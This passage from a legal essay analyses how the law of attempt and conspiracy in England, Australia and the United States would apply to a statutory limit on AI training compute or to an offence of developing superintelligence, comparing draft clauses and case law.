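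### Five forms against five difficulties

| Difficulty | Attempt to develop superintelligence | Copy of section 5 | Tool clause | Fixed-limit clause | Breach-of-duty clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. When preparation becomes attempt | Remains | Avoided | Avoided once a suitable thing exists | Avoided after the limit; returns before it | Avoided |
| 2. Proof of intent | Remains | Remains | Remains if "for" means purpose | Replaced by fault about the count | Avoided |
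| 3. Final crime not specific | Remains | Eased | Remains | Avoided | Avoided |
| 4. Impossibility | Returns as a denial of intent | Returns as a denial of intent | Depends on what "for" means | Avoided | Avoided |
| 5. Voluntary stopping | No defence in England | No defence | No defence | Stopping before the limit avoids guilt | No defence, but the breach is minor |

Difficulty 1 is that a person charged with attempting to develop superintelligence can always argue that they were still only preparing. That argument fails under the copy of section 5, because preparation is itself the crime. The tool clause doesn't distinguish between preparing and trying either, but it does require an object, and ordinary chips don't qualify. Under the breach-of-duty clause, the question is whether a plan was filed before the run started. The fixed-limit clause depends on a measurable number, so nobody above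 10^24 can claim to have been only preparing to exceed it.

Difficulty 2 is as serious under the copy of section 5 as under the law of attempt. Both charges succeed against the candid directors because of what their minutes record, and both would fail if the minutes had recorded only a wish for a better model. A tool clause has the same difficulty if "for" means purpose, and if it means capability, the coding assistant becomes a suspect tool. Under the fixed-limit clause, the prosecutor has to prove what the accused knew or suspected about the count, and she can use the plan, the job log and testimony from the people who read the weekly reports. Under the breach-of-duty clause, it is up to the accused to offer an excuse.

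The candid directors might say that by "superintelligence" they meant a system better than any human scientist, whereas the British draft defines it as a system that could overcome the police or the armed forces. This is difficulty 3, because a prosecutor charging attempt would have to show that the directors intended something that meets the legal definition. Copying section 5(2) would help if they had not chosen a design, but their general aim would still have to fit the definition. A tool clause has the same problem, because nobody can tell whether a thing is for making superintelligence without knowing what superintelligence is. The fixed-limit and breach-of-duty clauses would work even in a country whose law did not define superintelligence.

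Difficulty 4 returns under attempt because an engineer who had no faith in the method could deny intent, and the engineer could make the same denial under the copy of section 5. Under the tool clause, the argument that the software would never have worked is irrelevant if "for" means purpose, but it defeats the charge if "for" means capability. That argument is no defence under the fixed-limit clause, just as an empty road is no defence to drunk driving, and it does not excuse someone who failed to file a plan.

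The fixed-limit clause handles difficulty 5 best. If the candid directors read an alarming safety report the day after ordering their chips and cancel the order, they are already guilty under the copy of section 5, and their change of heart will affect only their sentence. Someone who deletes a forbidden tool has still possessed it. A company that halts its run at hour 27 has not committed the fixed-limit offence, so it has a reason to halt as the limit approaches. If it halts after hour 28, it would need the defence for prompt reporting. A company that failed to file a plan is still guilty if it stops the run, but the usual penalty would be a fine.

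### The attempt to pass the limit

Section 1(4) of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* applies the law of attempt to any offence that would be triable on indictment if completed. The few exceptions include conspiracy, aiding and abetting, helping offenders avoid justice, and encouraging suicide or serious self-harm. Preparatory offences are not among them, so the model clause would also create an offence of attempted unauthorised training unless Parliament excluded it.

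Section 4 gives an attempt the same maximum sentence as the full offence. Directors arrested at hour 20 could therefore face the same five years as directors whose run had finished. Under section 2, any rules on search, forfeiture and official consent to prosecution that apply to the full offence also apply to an attempt.

Parliament could avoid these difficulties by making the offence triable only by magistrates, because the offence of attempt in the 1981 Act does not cover such offences. The Act itself contains one, interfering with a vehicle with intent to steal it or something in it, which carries a maximum of three months. A thief who forces a car door can be guilty of that offence, but a thief whom police stop as he reaches for the handle is not guilty of attempting it. The sentence for a training offence of this kind would be far too short to deter a company with ten thousand chips.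 Conspiracy would also still apply, because it covers "any offence", although the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to the prosecution when only magistrates can try the planned offence.

Under the British draft bill, developing superintelligence and pursuing automated research would carry penalties on indictment, so a person could be charged with attempting either. The draft does not specify which court would try a failure to take precautions, so it is unclear whether a person could be charged with attempting that offence.

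A prosecutor would have to prove more about the accused's state of mind at hour 20 of the training run than at hour 28, when it passes 10^24. In *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014), undercover officers sold metal to scrap dealers and hinted that it was stolen. A person who handles criminal property is guilty if he suspects what it is, but this metal was not stolen, so prosecutors charged the dealers with an attempt. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because an attempt requires intent as to every element of the offence. An earlier decision, *R v Khan* (1990), had accepted recklessness about consent as enough for attempted rape, and the two are hard to reconcile. On the *Pace* approach, a developer who didn't much care whether the run passed 10^24 would commit no offence before hour 28, but would be guilty once it did.

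The problem of impossibility also arises here, but only as a question of arithmetic. Suppose faulty connections slow the cluster to 3 × 10^18 operations a second, so that the 72-hour run will end at 7.8 × 10^23 operations, below the limit of 10^24. If the directors believed the cluster was running at full speed and meant to pass the limit, sections 1(2) and 1(3) still make them guilty of the attempt.

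### How courts treat attempts and conspiracies to prepare

British prosecutors already charge attempts to commit possession offences. In 2015 a jury convicted Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, of attempting to possess a chemical weapon. He had ordered ricin on the dark web from an undercover FBI agent and received a harmless powder. He said he had been curious, and the judge sentenced him to eight years. Prosecutors also charge conspiracies to commit tool offences. In 2024 three men who ran a website that helped criminals bypass banks' one-time passcodes pleaded guilty to conspiring to make and supply articles for use in fraud.

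A charge of attempting the section 5 offence is possible in principle but would seldom be useful. A man who tries to order a gun and finds that the website has crashed has already engaged in "any conduct in preparation". An offence this wide leaves almost no earlier conduct for an attempt charge to cover, whereas an offence that starts at a fixed point leaves all the conduct before that point.

Conspiracy would create liability much earlier than attempt would. An agreement to train a model that might turn out superintelligent is probably not a conspiracy, because the planned conduct would not "necessarily" be an offence. An agreement to run this cluster for 72 hours without a licence would be one, because the arithmetic makes it certain that the run would be an offence. Both boards would be guilty as soon as they agreed, which could be months before the chips arrived. The prosecutor in the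 opening example would then have a charge that didn't depend on superintelligence.

A company could make its plan conditional, for example by deciding to continue past hour 27 only if the model was still improving. In *R v Jackson* (1985), men agreed to shoot a friend who was on trial in the leg, so that the judge would be lenient if the jury convicted him. The English Court of Appeal upheld their convictions for conspiring to pervert the course of justice, even though the friend might have been acquitted. A board that had settled what to do if the model kept improving would probably be guilty too, but a board that had put off the decision until hour 27 would not.

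Conspiracy, like attempt, requires a higher level of fault than the full offence. A conspirator must know or intend the facts that make the conduct criminal. In *R v Saik* (2006) the House of Lords quashed a money changer's conviction for conspiring to launder money because he had only suspected where the cash came from. A person also cannot conspire alone, or with a company that he alone controls, so a founder with a small firm and no partners would escape liability until the attempt began.

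Australian law reaches much the same position by statute. Section 11.1 of the federal Criminal Code applies attempt to offences generally, but requires conduct that is more than merely preparatory, and intention or knowledge for each physical element of the offence attempted. In *R v LK* (2010), another money-laundering case, the High Court held that recklessness about the source of the money was not enough for conspiracy either. Australian courts have repeatedly accepted conspiracies to prepare. In December 2010 a Melbourne jury convicted three men of conspiring to do acts in preparation for a terrorist act at Holsworthy Barracks in Sydney. One of them had visited the base, and another had telephoned Somalia to ask for religious approval. Each received 18 years in prison.

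Some American preparatory statutes include their own offence of attempt. Section 2339B of the federal criminal code forbids knowingly giving a foreign terrorist organisation "material support", such as money, weapons or people to work for it, and expressly covers attempts and conspiracies. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* (2010) reports that, under the courts' substantial-step test, the step must show unequivocally that the crime will happen unless something independent interrupts it. It is no defence that the supposed terrorists were undercover agents.

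The argument over preparation can still arise under this statute, as the case of Rafiq Sabir shows. Sabir was an emergency doctor about to return to a hospital job in Riyadh. In May 2005, at a flat in the Bronx, he met an FBI agent posing as an al-Qaeda recruiter. He swore allegiance to al-Qaeda, promised to treat its wounded fighters in Riyadh, and gave the agent his telephone numbers in code. A jury convicted him of conspiracy and of providing or attempting to provide support, and he received 25 years.

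In *United States v. Farhane*, a majority of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld both convictions. Judge Raggi held that the court must measure the substantial step against the offence charged. A step towards giving support "need not be planned to culminate in actual terrorist harm", so it was enough that Sabir had offered himself as an on-call doctor. She distinguished the earlier case of *Delvecchio*, where men had agreed terms with heroin suppliers and handed over their pager numbers. That was not an attempt to possess heroin, because they had not obtained the money or travelled to the place of sale.

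Chief Judge Dearie dissented on the attempt conviction in *United States v. Sabir*. He thought an attempt required some activity after the agreement, and the only independent evidence of one was "a pair of phone numbers". He feared that the majority was punishing thoughts. He also objected that the same oath and promise supported both the conspiracy and attempt convictions, so Sabir might have been punished twice for the same conduct. The same objection could arise if a board approved an unlicensed run and prosecutors relied on that decision to prove both a conspiracy and an attempt.

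On the majority's approach, a step towards training above 10^24 would be enough, and the prosecutor would not have to connect it with superintelligence. But *Delvecchio* suggests that reserving time on a cloud company's chips, without paying or having a job ready to run, would not be enough.

American courts have allowed further layers. In *United States v. Stewart*, which concerned a lawyer who had passed on messages from an imprisoned terrorist leader, the court upheld convictions for conspiring to support a conspiracy to murder. It rejected her argument that the underlying charge was a "logical absurdity". For a conspiracy under section 2339A, a neighbouring statute, another federal appeals court requires the accused to have joined a conspiracy to provide support, knowing and intending that the support would be used to prepare or carry out a specified violent crime abroad (Fourth Circuit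 2014). Prosecutors must therefore prove a link to the final crime, however many stages away it is. An offence of conspiring to break a compute limit would require no such link to the final harm unless the legislature added one.

### Why the new dispute is easier

It is easier to tell whether a training run has begun than whether a man with a rucksack has begun to kidnap somebody. Engineers usually submit a job to a queue, and the cluster then starts and runs it without them. Once an engineer has submitted a 72-hour job, nobody has to do anything more for the operation count to pass 10^24. She has done the last act required of her, which satisfies even the narrow English view of attempt, and the crime will happen unless someone intervenes. Before she submits the job, her work looks like preparation. A court could reasonably draw the line at submission and expect developers to understand it.

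Intent is easier to prove as well. Two numbers in the company's own records, the speed of the cluster and the planned length of the run, multiply to 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The defence could dispute the second number, because engineers often request more time than they need so that the software will not end their job early. A run set for 72 hours might have been meant to stop after 24, at 8.6 × 10^23 operations. The prosecutor would therefore look at how much data the run was due to process, the budget, and whether anyone had scheduled other work for the third day. These records exist whether or not the directors are candid, though the directors may well dispute them.

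The prosecutor could also wait. When police arrested Campbell outside the post office, letting him go further would have put a cashier in front of a man with an imitation gun. At hour 20, the prosecutor could let the run continue for less than eight hours and then charge the full offence. She would avoid any argument about preparation and would not have to prove more than recklessness. Waiting is safe only if the limit is well below the point at which a model becomes dangerous. If the limit were set at that point, she would have to act early, on the weaker charge.

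A regulator can intervene without charging anyone. Besides suspension notices, ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary send inspectors into a company on reasonable grounds to suspect that a superintelligence offence is about to happen. The inspectors could copy records, demand explanations and test the company's systems, and a separate notice could forbid the company to delete anything. An Act with a compute limit could attach the same powers to a suspected breach. An inspector who found an unlicensed 72-hour job at hour 5 could have it stopped that afternoon, whether or not prosecutors later charged anyone with attempt.

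A planned series of runs would be harder to deal with. A company without a licence might use 9 × 10^23 operations in January and intend to add 3 × 10^23 in June. Because operations are added up across all runs of the same model, the January run supplies three-quarters of the unlawful total. A court might treat that run as the first part of the offence, or as lawful work that became a problem only when the company submitted the June job. If the directors have agreed on the whole plan, a conspiracy charge avoids the question. If they have only a rough idea of what they will do in June, a charge of either attempt or conspiracy is unlikely to succeed.

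Courts may also have to decide what conduct the statute forbids. In *United States v. Ullah* (2026), the Second Circuit reversed a conviction under section 2339B because, on the proper reading of the statute, the evidence did not show that the defendant had provided support to a foreign terrorist organisation. It upheld his other convictions. Lawyers would similarly dispute the meaning of "training", for example where a company merges two finished models by averaging their internal values, which takes very little computation.

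Parliament could bring the full offence forward by making it a crime to start an unlicensed run that the person plans to take past the limit. Disputes about what counts as preparation would then concern the hours before the engineer submitted the job. If Parliament set the line earlier still, at writing the configuration file or ordering chips, the offence would cover conduct that looks more and more like ordinary business and would depend more on proof of purpose. The start of the run therefore seems about the right place for the line.

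An early charge has one serious drawback, which is that it leaves a company little legal reason to stop a run it has started. Under the model clause alone, a company that changes its mind at hour 20 can halt and avoid guilt. If the attempt began when the engineer submitted the job, halting would come too late, because English law has no defence of abandonment. Any Act that allowed attempt or early-start charges should therefore excuse people who stop voluntarily before the limit and report what they did, as the Model Penal Code roughly does.

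### Whom the clause convicts and whom it misses

A limit of 10^24 operations would cover a lot of ordinary work. DeepSeek's V3, which anyone can download, uses about 37 billion internal values on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per value per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that trained a similar model in Britain without a licence would commit the offence, although such models have been in wide use since the end of 2024 without seizing power.

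Supporters of a limit would reply that the commercial company could have applied for a licence. Its wrong would then be avoiding oversight, like that of someone who drives without a licence but hits nobody. That justifies punishing the company for failing to apply, but not treating its directors as if they had tried to build superintelligence. The reply also depends on the regulator granting licences for harmless runs within a reasonable time. If the regulator refused them all, the clause would ban medium-sized models.

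Terrorism law shows the risk of dropping the further purpose from an offence. In *United States v. Jumaev* (2018), a man had posted a single $300 cheque to a friend who had told him that a banned group needed money. The money never reached the group, and the man had no plot of his own and no contact with its members. A jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to provide material support, the same crimes as Sabir's. The judge could see how minor the conduct was and sentenced him to time served, but by then he had spent about six years in custody. A training offence would lead to similar cases unless its maximum sentence was modest and prosecutors used some judgment.

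The clause also fails to cover people who seek superintelligence with training runs below the limit. A team might believe it had found a method that needs little compute, run it at 9 × 10^23, and write in its notes that the aim is a system able to outwit every government. The fixed-limit clause would not cover that team, whether or not it was right about the method.

A separate offence of intending superintelligence could cover such a team. Prosecutors often pair charges like this, as they did in Incedal's case. The fixed limit would cover large runs whatever their purpose, so the intent offence would be needed only for smaller ones. Intent would sometimes be easy to prove. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that superintelligence was its one goal and its one product.

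But the intent offence brings back all of difficulty 2 and much of difficulty 3. Safe Superintelligence could argue that a safe system by definition does not threaten the state. And if the offence covered "any conduct", it would remove the certainty that made the fixed limit attractive, because a researcher well below 10^24 could no longer rely on a meter reading to show that she was within the law.

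Relying on attempt could also damage the licensing scheme. A regulator needs applicants to explain what they hope a run will produce, and no sensible lawyer would let a client answer frankly if the answer could support a life sentence. The American rule about registered weapons suggests a partial remedy: forbidding prosecutors to use the application as evidence of an earlier offence. That would protect honest applicants but would also let a company put its worst plans into its application and so keep that document out of court.

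A narrower intent offence would do less damage. It could apply only to people who train a model above some low floor, perhaps the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty begins supervision, as part of a settled plan to build superintelligence. The German courts' requirement of firm resolve would exclude people who only fantasise about building it, and the floor would exclude a student who declares that aim but trains only small models on a laptop. The offence would still catch almost nobody who kept their plans secret. Its main use would be against small teams that announced their plans, and a suspension notice could probably stop those teams sooner.
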